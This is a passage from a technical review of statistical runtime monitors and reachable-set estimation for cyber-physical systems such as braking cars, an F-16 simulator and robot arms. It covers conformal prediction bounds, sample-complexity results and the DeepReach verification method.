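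The third limitation is that a new unsafe set requires new labels, a new network and a new calibration. The small classifiers of Phan and colleagues train in seconds, and most of the work is in the labelling. For the monitors of random systems, Cairoli and colleagues report training times of 30 minutes to 6 hours, and about 20 hours to generate the data for the largest buildings and gene networks. An engineer who has stored the simulated runs can use them to compute the robustness of a new requirement, but still has to retrain the network.

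Some changes don't require retraining because the network can take them as inputs. The braking monitor works for an obstacle anywhere on a straight road because its input is the gap, not the obstacle's position. Phan and colleagues similarly used the constants of their nerve-cell model as inputs and let them vary by 50% in either direction. Accuracy was at least 99.7% with one or two varying constants. With five, it fell to 97.8% and the missed-alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 1.5%, because the same 110,000 training states had to cover a much larger space. A simple unsafe set could also be an input, described for example by the position and radius of a round obstacle. This becomes impractical when the number of obstacles changes or the requirement takes a new form. A network that forecasts the trajectory avoids the problem, because the monitor can check a new requirement on the same forecast.

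## Trajectory predictors that serve any safety requirement

A trajectory predictor forecasts a system's future states from its past ones, without using any safety requirement. Lindemann and colleagues build their STL monitors around such a predictor. Each monitor appends the forecast states to the observed ones and computes the requirement's robustness on the whole trajectory, treating the forecast states as if they had been observed.

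The predictor is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The method treats the predictor as a black box, so any other predictor could replace the LSTM. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that evaluate robots' behaviour, classifies the method as temporal-logic scoring, which it finds to be the most common way of checking whole trajectories.

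Lindemann and colleagues use conformal prediction to account for forecast errors. Their direct method bounds the error in the robustness, and their indirect method bounds the error in each forecast state.

### Bounding the error in robustness

The direct method's nonconformity score is the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness. It is positive when the forecast was too optimistic. The engineer computes this score on K calibration runs and takes the bound C in the usual way. With probability at least 1 − δ, a new run then satisfies

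actual robustness ≥ predicted robustness − C

The monitor passes the run if the predicted robustness is greater than C, and otherwise raises an alarm. As with other marginal guarantees, at most a fraction δ of all runs pass and then violate the requirement, but the fraction of passed runs that violate it can be higher than δ.

The car that brakes from 20 m/s with an obstacle 35 m ahead might be required to stay at least 2 m from the obstacle for the next four seconds. In this example, every brake strength from 6 to 8 m/s² is equally likely, and the predictor always forecasts 7. It predicts a stop after 28.6 m, which leaves a gap of 6.4 m and a robustness of 4.4. With a very large calibration set and δ = 0.05, C is 4.2 m. The guaranteed robustness is 4.4 − 4.2 = 0.2, so the monitor passes the run. This is reasonable, because the car comes closer than 2 m in only 3% of such stops.

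Lindemann and colleagues also suggest trying many values of δ to find the smallest at which a run would pass. This value can rank runs by how safe they look, but it is not the probability that a given run will fail, because the guarantee applies only to a δ the engineer fixed in advance.

### Bounding the error at every step

The indirect method builds a region around each forecast state and assumes the worst inside it:

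1. For each of the H future time steps, measure the distance between the forecast state and the actual state in every calibration run. Compute a conformal bound for that step at the stricter level δ/H.
2. Around each forecast state, draw a ball whose radius is the bound for that step.
3. For each inequality in the requirement, find its lowest value inside each ball. For time steps that have already passed, use the observed state.
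4. Combine these lowest values with the usual minimum and maximum rules. If the result is positive, the run passes.

Each ball fails to contain the true state with probability at most δ/H. By the union bound (Boole's inequality), the probability that at least one of the H balls fails is at most δ. If none fails, each inequality's true margin is at least its worst-case margin. Taking minima and maxima preserves this order, so the same holds for the whole formula. Negation would reverse the order, so the engineer first rewrites the formula without it.

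The lowest value in a ball can be hard to find. A quick substitute is the value at the forecast state minus L times the radius, where L is the most the value can change per unit of distance. Lindemann and colleagues give L = 1 for the gap between two agents, which is correct if only one agent's position is uncertain. If a single Euclidean ball covers both positions, each agent can move towards the other by about 0.71 times the radius, so L has to be √2, or about 1.41.

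Suppose the braking monitor checks the gap after one, two, three and four seconds. Each step gets a quarter of δ, or 0.0125, and the radius for the fourth second is 4.6 m. In the worst case the gap is then 1.8 m, which violates the requirement, so the monitor raises an alarm for a run that the direct method passed. The union bound is more conservative than necessary here because it allows for large errors at different time steps to occur on different stops. In this example all the errors have the same cause, so a stop with weak brakes has large errors in the second, third and fourth seconds.

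The waste grows with the number of steps. With 200 steps and δ = 0.05, each step gets 0.00025, so a finite bound requires at least 3,999 calibration trajectories, compared with 19 for the direct method.

### A fighter jet and a simulated car

Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on an F-16 fighter simulator with 16 state variables. In each run, the aircraft started at a random speed, altitude and orientation and manoeuvred to avoid hitting the ground. They trained the LSTM on 1,520 runs, calibrated on 5,680 and tested on 100. The LSTM predicted future altitude using only the altitude up to that point. At 2.3 seconds into each run, the monitor had to predict whether the aircraft would stay at or above 750 m for the next two seconds, or 200 time steps.

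With the direct method at δ = 0.05, the error in robustness stayed within the bound in 96 of the 100 test runs. With either method, no run that passed went on to violate the requirement. The indirect method gave clearly lower estimates of the robustness, partly because of how the bounds are calculated. With 5,680 calibration runs, the direct bound is the 5,397th smallest error, but the indirect bound at each step is the largest error, so a single badly forecast run can set the radius for every flight.

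The second experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator, with two neural-network controllers that steer a car through a long left-hand bend. One had learned to imitate an expert driver. The other used a control barrier function, a safety condition on the state, learned from expert demonstrations. For each controller, Lindemann and colleagues used 700 runs for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. They checked two requirements with the same LSTMs:

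- After the first ten seconds, the car must stay within 2.25 m of the centre of its lane.
- Whenever the car is 1.25 m or more off centre, it must start a five-second stretch within 1.25 m no more than five seconds later.

For the first requirement, the error stayed within the direct bound in 95 of 100 runs with each controller. For the second, it stayed within the bound in 98 runs with the imitating controller and 92 with the other. The 92 is not concerning, because with 200 calibration runs the true coverage can easily be anywhere from about 92% to 98%, and using 100 test runs adds more chance variation. In 4 of the 400 checks, the monitor passed a run that then violated the requirement.

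The indirect method could not be tested on the car because CARLA runs in real time, which makes data slow to collect. With 200 calibration runs, the indirect method gives a finite bound for at most ten future steps.

Both experiments used one fixed calibration set for all test runs, although the guarantee is an average over calibration sets. This matters little for the F-16, where the calibration set is large. Both experiments also fixed the moment of prediction, at 2.3 seconds into the flight for the F-16 and at one particular place in the bend for the car. A monitor in use predicts repeatedly, and its errors two seconds into a manoeuvre may differ from those five seconds in. It would need a separate bound for each moment, or one bound on the largest error of a whole run. The calibration runs must also line up with the current run, which is simple for a manoeuvre with a definite start but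 much harder for an hour of city driving.

### One score for all time steps

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the union bound by giving each run a single score:

R = max(α₁R₁, α₂R₂, …, α_T R_T)

Here R_t is the forecast error at step t, T is the number of steps, and each α_t is a positive weight. One conformal bound C on R covers all the steps at once, because R ≤ C means every error R_t is at most C/α_t. The radius at step t is therefore C/α_t. Calibration at δ = 0.05 again needs only 19 runs, plus separate runs for choosing the weights.

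The weights determine where the region is tight. Equal weights give every step the same radius. Errors usually grow with time, so this radius suits the last step but is far too large for the first. A simple remedy is to set each weight to one divided by the largest error seen at that step. Cleaveland and colleagues instead search for the weights that sum to 1 and minimise the bound C. They reformulate the search as a linear complementarity program, a set of linear conditions in which at least one variable of each specified pair must be zero, and prove that the reformulation does not change the optimal value.

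For the braking car, the choices compare as follows:

| Method | Radius after 1 s | Radius after 4 s | Smallest gap allowed for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | – | 2.2 m | Pass |
| Separate bound for each step | 0.5 m | 4.6 m | 1.8 m | Alarm |
| One score, equal weights | 4.2 m | 4.2 m | 2.2 m | Pass |
| One score, weights from largest errors | 0.5 m | 4.5 m | 1.9 m | Alarm |

Equal weights do best here because this requirement depends only on the final gap. They would do badly if a pedestrian stood close to the car's path one second ahead, because they would give that moment's forecast a margin of 4.2 m even though its error never exceeds half a metre. No set of weights is best for every requirement, which is a drawback for a method meant to serve all of them.

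Lindemann and colleagues' survey compares the options on simulated pedestrians, forecast 20 steps (2.5 seconds) ahead. The experiment used 596 calibration runs, had a coverage target of 95% and was repeated 500 times. On average, separate bounds covered the whole path in 99.4% of cases. Both versions of the single score covered it in 94.6%, with smaller regions. The optimised weights gave the smallest regions but took 0.08 seconds to compute, compared with 0.0002 seconds for the simple ones, and the time can rise steeply with more steps. This calculation happens before operation, so it doesn't slow the monitor down.

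A newer F-16 example in the same survey shows that the union bound caused only part of the indirect method's excess coverage. The aircraft had to stay above 100 feet and, whenever it was below 300 feet, fly no faster than 650 feet per second. With 700 calibration runs, the direct method's bound held in 93.4% of 500 repeats, a shortfall from 95% that chance could explain. The indirect method used the single score but still covered far more than 95% of runs, because it assumes the worst for every inequality at every step, and a real flight rarely goes wrong in all these ways at once.

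The shape of the region also matters. A ball allows the same error in every direction, but a car's forecast may be several metres off along the road and only a few centimetres off across it. A ball large enough to contain the error along the road also covers the neighbouring lane.

### Left or right

Some systems have several quite different possible futures. If half the cars at a T-junction turn left and half turn right, a network trained to minimise its average squared error predicts the average of the two paths, which leads straight ahead into the wall, a path that no car takes. In their 2023 tutorial, Cairoli and colleagues point out that Lindemann and colleagues apply conformal prediction to the expected trajectory of the process rather than to its distribution.

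The guarantee still holds, but it is much less useful. If the two paths end 10 m either side of the forecast, a ball that contains both has a radius of at least 10 m. That ball also contains the wall, so the indirect method raises an alarm for every car. The direct method can do better because it can learn that the predicted collisions never happen. But if a parked lorry blocks the left-hand road, the bound has to cover the left-turning half of the cars, so the monitor also raises an alarm for the right-turning half.

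Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, propose a monitor called GenQPM that gives a separate answer for each kind of future, which they call a mode. It works as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model on recorded trajectories. Such a model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps, so it can generate many different futures from the same current state.
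2. Sort the generated futures into modes, such as "left", "right" and "straight on", with a classifier or a known rule.
3. Compute the robustness of every generated future. For each mode, take the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles.
4. Correct each range with conformal prediction, using only calibration runs of that mode.

At the junction, the monitor could report a robustness of −4 to −2 for a left turn and 8 to 11 for a right turn. A planner that controls the car can then choose to turn right. If the planner doesn't control the car, the direction of the turn remains uncertain, but the actual robustness will fall in one of the two ranges with the guaranteed probability.

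All experiments used simulated data, with 3,000 training trajectories for each system and a coverage target of 90% in every mode. Cairoli and colleagues compared GenQPM with a version that ignores modes and gives a single range for all of them. GenQPM's width is the combined width of its ranges, counting overlaps once.

| Test | Width, one range | Width, GenQPM | Coverage in each mode |
|---|---|---|---|
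| Signal with three stable levels | 23.2 | 10.8 | 90.5%, 90.4%, 89.9% |
| Crossroads, no right turn | 15.4 | 7.4 | 99.7%, 95.3%, 96.0% |
| Crossroads, keep away from another car | 10.0 | 11.9 | 93.9%, 86.6%, 89.4% |
| Crossroads, both rules and a pedestrian | 15.0 | 8.5 | 97.3%, 92.6%, 95.6% |
| Robot in a room with obstacles | 1.1 | infinite | 86.2%, 90.1%, 90.3%, 88.0% |

GenQPM's ranges were roughly half as wide as the single range when some modes were safe and others were not. For the signal, the single range ran from about −15 to 5, so it did not show which level was safe. When a pedestrian who might cross the road appeared at the crossroads, the range for driving straight shifted towards violation. In the test with only the other car, every mode was safe, so there was little to separate, and GenQPM's ranges were 18% wider.

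The robot rarely took two of its four routes, and some ranges for those routes were infinite. Rare groups cause this problem in any method that calibrates each group separately. The paper reports that coverage always met the target in each mode, but its table has values as low as 86.2%. The test set had only 200 different starting states, so the shortfalls could be due to chance.

A learned classifier can also sort futures into the wrong modes, so if its groups replace the true modes, the guarantee holds for those groups but not necessarily for the true modes. In these tests, a well-trained classifier increased the signal's width only slightly, from 10.80 to 10.82.

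### What carries over to a new requirement

The main advantage over monitors trained for one requirement, such as those of Neural Predictive Monitoring, is that the same network can be used when the requirement changes, though the calibration may have to be redone. The direct method's C bounds the errors in the robustness of one formula, so a new formula needs a new C. To find it, the engineer computes the new formula's robustness on the stored calibration runs and their forecasts, then sorts the errors, which takes far less work than training a network. GenQPM does the same for each mode. The indirect method needs no recalibration because its balls don't depend on the formula.

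This difference matters when a vehicle has many requirements. Ten direct bounds at δ = 0.05 can each fail on different runs, so at least one may fail on up to half of all runs. If the indirect balls contain the trajectory, the lower bounds for all ten requirements hold at once.

Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, get the same benefit with smaller predictions, for requirements about the recent past. The designer lists basic statements, such as "the car kept its distance throughout the last K steps", and a network estimates the robustness of each one. For any formula that joins these statements with "and" and "or", the monitor takes minima and maxima of the estimates, so the resulting error is never larger than the largest error among them. One calibration therefore covers every such formula.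 Hoxha and colleagues also tried estimating only the current distances and speeds and building the history from those estimates. That gave tighter bounds for short histories, but for long ones the bounds from the listed statements were up to four times tighter. A statement that the listed ones can't express still requires a new network.

Forecasts, too, can be reused only for requirements about the quantities and times they cover. The first F-16 network predicts only altitude, so it can't check a speed limit, and a forecast that ends after two seconds can't check a requirement about the third second. To serve any requirement, a predictor has to forecast every quantity a future requirement might mention, over the longest horizon anyone might need. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that trajectory predictors can be harder to obtain and take more engineering effort than networks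 that predict robustness directly. If the requirement will never change, much of that effort goes into details the monitor doesn't use.

Trajectory predictors and oracle-trained classifiers also learn from different data. A trajectory predictor needs recordings of complete runs, but no model of the system and no oracle. It forecasts what the system is likely to do, so an engineer who wants a worst-case answer has to use an oracle-trained classifier or a guaranteed reachable set.

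The indirect method can help explain an alarm. It computes a worst-case value for each inequality at each time step, so the monitor can report, for example, that the altitude is fine but the speed may be too high 1.5 seconds from now. A planner could then slow down instead of abandoning the manoeuvre. The direct method returns only a number, as does a network trained to predict robustness. GenQPM can display the generated futures that violate the requirement, but Cairoli and colleagues warn that these may not be realistic, because the guarantee covers the robustness values and not the trajectories themselves.

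### Bounds that are too wide

The most common complaint about these monitors is that their bounds are too wide to be useful. Cleaveland and colleagues, who include Lindemann and Pappas from the original STL paper, call the earlier step-by-step regions unnecessarily conservative and impractical for motion planning.

Much of the width is avoidable. The direct method never splits δ between time steps, the single score removes that split from the indirect method, and GenQPM stops one mode from widening the range for another. In the braking example, the direct method's smallest gap of 2.2 m is also the true 5% quantile, so a valid lower bound at that level can't be any higher, and the remaining width reflects real uncertainty about the brakes.

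This reply is weaker for systems whose uncertainty varies from state to state. The direct method subtracts the same C from every forecast, so calm flights get the margin that turbulent ones need. The quantile networks that Cairoli and colleagues train for a single requirement predict a range that adapts to each state. An engineer can make the direct method partly adaptive by scaling its errors with an uncertainty estimate, if that estimate is good. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that nothing guarantees the tightest possible region, because the region's size depends on how well the engineer chooses the score.

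None of these papers tests a trajectory-based monitor and a quantile network on the same system, so it is unclear which family gives narrower bounds in practice. For a particular vehicle, an engineer can find out what makes the bounds wide by running the direct and indirect methods on the same calibration runs. If only the indirect method raises too many alarms, the balls are the cause. If both do, either the vehicle needs a better predictor or its future is hard to predict.

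## Reachable sets learned from samples and how they are checked

Trajectory predictors forecast one run at a time. An engineer with a simulator, even a black-box one, can instead estimate the whole reachable set by simulating many runs from random starting states and fitting a shape around their endpoints. Engineers can also use random simulations to check a reachable set that a neural network has learned. Both approaches sample only some of the possible runs, so their guarantees are statistical.

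### Fitting a shape to endpoints

Suppose an engineer simulates 1,000 stops from 20 m/s, with brake strengths drawn uniformly at random between 6 and 8 m/s², and takes the interval from the shortest stopping distance to the longest. A new stop simulated the same way falls outside this interval only if it is the shortest or longest of all 1,001, which has a probability of 2/1,001, or about 0.2%.

This is a simple case of scenario optimization, which finds the smallest shape of a given kind, such as a box or an ellipsoid, that contains all the sampled endpoints. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use a standard rule for the number of samples:

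N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d)

With this many samples, the probability that a new endpoint falls outside the shape is at most ε. β is the chance of drawing samples for which this claim is false, and d is the number of quantities that define the shape, which is two for an interval, 12 for a box in six dimensions and 27 for an ellipsoid in six dimensions. For ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻⁶, the rule requires about 31,600 samples for the interval, 51,600 for the box and 81,600 for the ellipsoid. The rule is conservative, and an exact calculation for the interval gives about 16,700.

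A single extreme run can make the shape much larger, so the engineer can discard a few of the most extreme samples and accept a weaker guarantee. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, prove that split conformal prediction is a special case of this procedure. In the earlier example with 19 stopping errors, discarding the largest error (3.4 m) leaves a maximum of 2.1 m, which equals the conformal bound. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) shows that the two methods also give identical estimates of reachable sets. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) relaxes the requirement for selected trajectories instead of discarding them, so the user can trade the size of the set against the strength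 of the guarantee.

Boxes and ellipsoids fit poorly if the reachable set is bent or has several parts. A Christoffel function can follow such shapes. It assigns each point y a number that is low where endpoints are dense and high far away from them:

C(y) = z(y)ᵀ M⁻¹ z(y), where M is the average of z(Y)z(Y)ᵀ over the sampled endpoints Y

Here z(y) is a list of powers and products of the state variables up to a chosen degree. The estimated set contains every point where C is below a threshold. With one variable and degree one, z(y) is (1, y) and C(y) = 1 + (y − m)²/s², where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the endpoints, so the estimated set is an interval around m. With more variables, degree one gives an ellipsoid, and higher degrees allow the set to bend or have separate parts. The threshold can be the largest value of C among the samples, or a conformal bound computed from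 held-out endpoints.

A third estimator is the convex hull of the endpoints. It tends to be slightly too small at the edges, because the samples rarely include the most extreme states, but it fills any holes and dents in the true set. Another estimator is the union of balls of fixed radius centered on the endpoints, which keeps holes larger than the balls.

### Testing a finished set

The holdout method separates fitting from testing. The engineer constructs the set by any method, then simulates N new runs and checks that all their endpoints fall inside it.

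Suppose that the set misses more than a fraction ε of the probability. Each new endpoint then falls inside with a probability below 1 − ε, so all N fall inside with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep this chance of a wrong pass at or below β, the engineer needs

N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε)), or roughly ln(1/β)/ε

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives 13,809 new samples. If none of them is a failure, then with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ the set misses at most 0.1% of the probability. Raising the confidence from 1 − 10⁻³ to 1 − 10⁻⁶ only doubles the number of samples, but reducing ε by a factor of ten requires ten times as many.

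The number of test samples needed does not depend on the shape of the set or on how many variables the system has. Samples used to fit the shape don't count towards this number, and a test that allows one endpoint outside the set needs about 16,700. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, find that the holdout method can greatly reduce the number of samples needed for a tight set, and recommend it when simulations take little compute.

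### Little probability, large distance

A reachable set that misses very little probability can still leave out an unsafe state. Suppose a car brakes hard next to a parked lorry. In almost every simulated stop it stays in its lane, but in one run in 100,000 a tyre bursts and the car veers. The endpoints of these rare runs form a thin spike, three metres long, that reaches the lorry.

A test with 13,809 stops has an 87% chance of containing no burst tyre. In that case, the engineer approves a set without the spike. The guarantee is correct, since the set misses only 0.001% of the probability. But the set's edge is three metres short of where the car can end up, so the monitor reports that the car cannot hit the lorry.

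If tyres burst in one out of 100,000 real stops, an operator may decide to accept the risk. But if the engineer drew the starting states evenly from a box, 0.001% is only the share of samples in which a tyre burst, and bursts may be much more common on the road.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, therefore measure accuracy by the Hausdorff distance between the true set and the estimate. This is the farthest that any point in either set lies from the nearest point of the other. In the example it is at least three metres, however little probability the spike contains.

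### How many samples geometric accuracy requires

Liu and colleagues, who published their result in July 2026, ask how many endpoints one needs to get the Hausdorff distance below a chosen r. Without further assumptions, no number is enough, because a spike can always be too thin for the samples to hit. They make four:

- The starting set has the same volume as a ball of radius R in n dimensions, where n is the number of state variables.
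- It has no thin parts. Every point in it lies in a ball of radius r₀ that fits inside the set. (The formal condition is slightly stronger.)
- The rates of change at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. Over a time T, two trajectories can then move apart by a factor of at most e^(LT).
- The sampling density is at least a fraction ρ of the uniform density everywhere in the starting set.

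These assumptions connect probability to distance. Take any reachable endpoint. All starting states within e^(−LT)·r of its own starting state end within r of it. Because the starting set has no thin parts and the density has a minimum, these states have a probability of at least ρ·(e^(−LT)·r/2R)ⁿ, so enough samples will eventually hit every neighbourhood. The upper bound follows from covering the reachable set with small balls and requiring a sample in each one:

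N ≥ (4·e^(LT)·R/r)ⁿ/ρ · [ ln((8·e^(LT)·R/r)ⁿ) + ln(1/δ) ]

With this many samples, every reachable state lies within r of the estimate with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the probability of drawing a sample for which this fails, which is written β in the scenario and holdout rules. The only condition on the estimate is that it contains all the sampled endpoints. Bounding the Hausdorff distance also requires a bound on how far the estimate extends beyond the true set. For a union of balls, this is at most the radius of the balls, but a convex hull can extend much farther if the true set has a large hole.

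The lower bound applies to every estimator that uses independent endpoints. If

N < (e^(LT)·R/r)ⁿ / 2ⁿ⁺¹ · ln(1/(2δ)),

then some system that meets the assumptions makes the estimator miss the target accuracy with a probability above δ. The theorem requires R to be at least 4r₀ and r to be small enough relative to r₀.

If LT = 1, R/r = 10, δ = 0.05 and r₀ = R/5, the lower bound is e² × 100/8 × ln 10, or about 213 samples, for two variables and e⁶ × 10⁶/128 × ln 10, or about 7.3 million samples, for six.

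| State variables | Lower bound | Upper bound, even sampling (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 213 | 163,000 |
| 6 | 7.3 million | 58 trillion |

Liu and colleagues describe the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, which is true of how they grow as r shrinks in a fixed number of dimensions. But their constants differ so much that with six variables the upper bound is about eight million times the lower one, and the true requirement could be anywhere in between.

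The proof of the lower bound compares two almost identical systems. Each starts in a ball with a small hole in a different place. The samples distinguish the systems only if an endpoint lands where the other system has its hole, and without such an endpoint the estimator can only guess between them. In the example above, about one endpoint in 185 lands there with two variables, and about one in 6.3 million with six.

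A safety monitor can avoid guessing by treating both holes as reachable, which causes false alarms but no missed alarms. Under the theorem, this estimate is a failure because it extends more than r beyond the true set. The theorem rules out learning a set that is accurate in both directions from few samples. A user who tolerates false alarms can use fewer samples on these two systems, but other systems may have a spike where these have a hole.

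The bound is also a worst case over all systems that meet the assumptions. In the proof, every distance grows by the full factor e^(LT). Many real systems have controllers that pull trajectories together, so these systems may need far fewer samples.

The minimum density also affects accuracy in practice. Liu and colleagues sampled starting states from a disc that the dynamics stretched into an ellipse about 5.4 units long and 2 wide. After a million samples spread evenly over the disc, the Christoffel estimate was off by 0.007 on average. With as many samples from a density that fell quickly to zero towards the disc's edge, it was still off by 0.18, because few samples landed near the edge.

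### Choosing the samples adaptively

Adversarial sampling is a deliberate search for the edge of the reachable set. It starts with random runs and computes the centre and spread of their endpoints. It then shifts each starting state in the direction that moves its endpoint away from the centre, simulates again and repeats the process.

The lower bound doesn't directly apply to this method, because its proof requires independent samples and here each new starting state depends on the earlier endpoints. An adaptive method might therefore need fewer samples than the bound, but only experiments can show how well it performs.

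Liu and colleagues tried both kinds of sampling on a simulated robot arm with two, three or four links, which has four, six or eight state variables. They estimated the reachable set by the convex hull and measured how fast the error fell as they added samples. From their fitted slopes, one can calculate how many times as many samples it takes to halve the error:

| State variables | Random sampling | Adversarial sampling |
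|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 times | 7 times |
| 6 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 8 | 65 times | 23 times |

With 3,000 samples, adversarial sampling reduced the error by 39%, 36% and 31% for the three arms. With three samples or fewer, it sometimes increased the error, probably because it concentrated the samples in a few extreme directions.

According to the abstract, adversarial sampling improves the constants but not the scaling, yet the error fell at a faster rate with it for all three arms. The number of samples needed to halve the error still rises steeply with the number of variables. Three arms and at most a few thousand samples are too few to tell whether the advantage would last in higher dimensions.

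Another way to cover the gaps between samples is to enlarge each simulated trajectory by a bound on how far neighbouring trajectories can stray from it. This gives a firm guarantee if the bound is valid. Liu and colleagues point out that tight bounds are rarely available for learned controllers, and that bounds estimated from samples may be too low.

### Conformal tubes around a learned model

If there is no simulator, an engineer can learn one from recordings and use conformal prediction to account for its errors. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, February 2026) describes such a method. The method trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and the control action. Applying the network repeatedly, with the controller choosing the actions, gives a predicted state for each of K steps.

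The errors in these predictions on 1,000 calibration runs determine a radius for each step, using either a separate bound per step or the single weighted score of Cleaveland and colleagues. Balls of these radii around the predicted states form a tube, which is clear if no ball touches the unsafe set. The target is for 90% of runs to stay inside their tubes at every step.

To assess a controller, Ma and colleagues compute tubes from 2,000 new starting states and count the clear ones. Their theorem then gives a lower bound on the probability that a run is safe:

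P(safe) ≥ ( share of clear tubes − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ) ) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

N is the number of new starting states, α is the miscoverage level of the tubes (0.1) and δ allows for unlucky samples (0.05). If all 2,000 tubes are clear, the bound is (1 − 0.030) × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%, which is the highest bound any controller can get in this set-up.

The theorem assumes that the tubes' guarantee holds for every fixed starting state, but conformal prediction provides it only on average over starting states, so the proof has a gap. A simpler argument needs only the average guarantee. A run can be unsafe only if its tube touches the unsafe set or the run leaves its tube. With 2,000 clear tubes, the holdout bound gives 95% confidence that at most 0.15% of tubes touch the unsafe set. About 10% of runs may leave their tubes, so roughly 90% of runs are safe, which is higher than 83%.

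Ma and colleagues also train the controller itself to keep its tubes narrow and clear of unsafe states, gradually increasing the number of steps. They tested this method against five other learning methods in seven simulated settings. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, none of the other controllers had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second. Theirs had a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps. In the drone tasks, some of the others had equally long guarantees, but only because the drone had learned to stay roughly where it was. A safety guarantee therefore has to be considered together with how well the controller performs its task.

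The single weighted score usually gave much the same guarantees as the separate bounds, but the separate bounds did better in one drone task. The network and the radii are specific to one controller, because a different controller takes the system to other states, where the network's errors may be larger. All the tests assume that the system can observe its full state.

### A network that solves the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

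The methods described so far sample forward from the starting states. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) instead learns the value function of the Hamilton-Jacobi game, which gives the worst-case safety margin under the best control. This function is usually computed on a grid, but for nine variables at 100 points per axis, the grid would need 10¹⁸ points. DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns the value.

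The differential equation supplies the error signal, so the training states don't need labels. Training draws random states and times, inserts the network's output and its derivatives into the equation, and adjusts the network to reduce the residual, the amount by which the two sides differ. A second loss term trains the network to output the current safety margin at a horizon of zero. Without it, the network could learn a constant, which satisfies the equation but is useless.

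In the braking example, the correct solution until the car stops is V = d − vτ + 3τ², where d is the gap, v is the speed and τ is the horizon. If the network has learned d − vτ + 4τ² instead, its derivative with respect to τ is −v + 8τ, but the other side of the equation is −v + 6τ. The residual is 2τ, so training pushes the network towards the correct solution at every horizon above zero.

Because the equation contains derivatives, the network's derivatives must be accurate too. The common ReLU networks consist of flat pieces, so their derivatives jump from one constant to another. Bansal and Tomlin use sine activations, which have smooth derivatives. When they compared these with alternatives on a chase between two vehicles, the alternatives had errors about ten times as large.

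That chase has three variables and a nearly exact known solution. The network misclassified 0.43% of the volume of states after about 16 hours of training on one graphics processor. Training on a six-variable description of the same chase took 17 hours and gave similar accuracy. Training time seems to depend more on how complicated the value function is than on the number of variables.

The nine-dimensional problem has one pursuer and two vehicles trying to escape. The usual shortcut is to analyse each pair of vehicles separately. DeepReach found unsafe states that this shortcut misses, from which the pursuer can force the other two vehicles to collide with each other. In the ten-dimensional problem, two oncoming cars have to pass a stranded vehicle on a narrow road. The networks for the two problems took 20 and 25 hours to train. Neither problem has an exact solution to compare with, so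 the evidence consists of example trajectories.

Bansal and Tomlin themselves say that a learned solution will inevitably contain errors, which makes safety guarantees difficult. A later convergence theorem addresses part of this problem. Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, proves that if the training loss of a sequence of networks goes to zero, their values converge uniformly to the true value function. The theorem makes these assumptions:

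- The states, controls, disturbances and rates of change are all bounded.
- The equation has a unique classical solution, meaning a value function with no kinks.
- The loss measures the largest residual anywhere, whereas the original DeepReach uses an average, which can be small even if the residual is large in a small region.

Value functions often have kinks. For a drone between two walls, for example, the distance to the nearest wall has a kink halfway between them. Hofgard considers the second assumption unproblematic for the two-vehicle chase, but Bansal and Tomlin note that the boundary of its unsafe region isn't smooth everywhere. The value function usually has a kink where the boundary isn't smooth.

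The theorem also doesn't give the size of the error at any particular loss, and training never reaches a loss of zero. In practice, one estimates the largest residual from samples, which can miss a narrow peak. Still, in Hofgard's experiment, about five minutes of further training with the largest residual visibly improved a network that had trained for 16 hours with the average.

### Correcting a learned safe set

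Lin and Bansal check such a network by simulation, whatever its training loss. They treat a state as safe if its learned value exceeds a chosen level. A higher level gives a smaller and more cautious set. The check has four steps:

1. Draw N random states from the learned safe set.
2. Simulate a run from each one, using the controller that the network defines.
3. Count the runs that reach the unsafe set, and call this number k.
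4. Find the smallest ε for which a set with a fraction ε of unsafe states would produce k failures or fewer with probability at most β.

In symbols, step 4 requires

Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, with the sum running from i = 0 to k

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. With no failures, only the first term remains, and the condition is the holdout bound (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. Lin and Bansal derive the same formula from scenario optimization and from conformal prediction. In the conformal version, the safe fraction of the set follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution.

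In a nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles, 731 of 3,684,118 simulated runs failed, or about 0.02%. With 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the learned set was safe. Lin and Bansal normally set β, the maximum chance of a false guarantee in one attempt, to 10⁻¹⁶. This makes it possible to try many levels and keep the best one, because the total chance of a false guarantee after a million attempts is still at most 10⁻¹⁰.

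The earlier method accepted only sets with no failures, so a few bad states could force it to discard a large region. On the same problem, it verified a safe volume of 0.56 at a safety level of 99.999%. Allowing some failures raised the volume to 0.81 but lowered the safety level to 99.974%. This permits 26 times the fraction of unsafe states, so whether the larger volume is worth it depends on the application.

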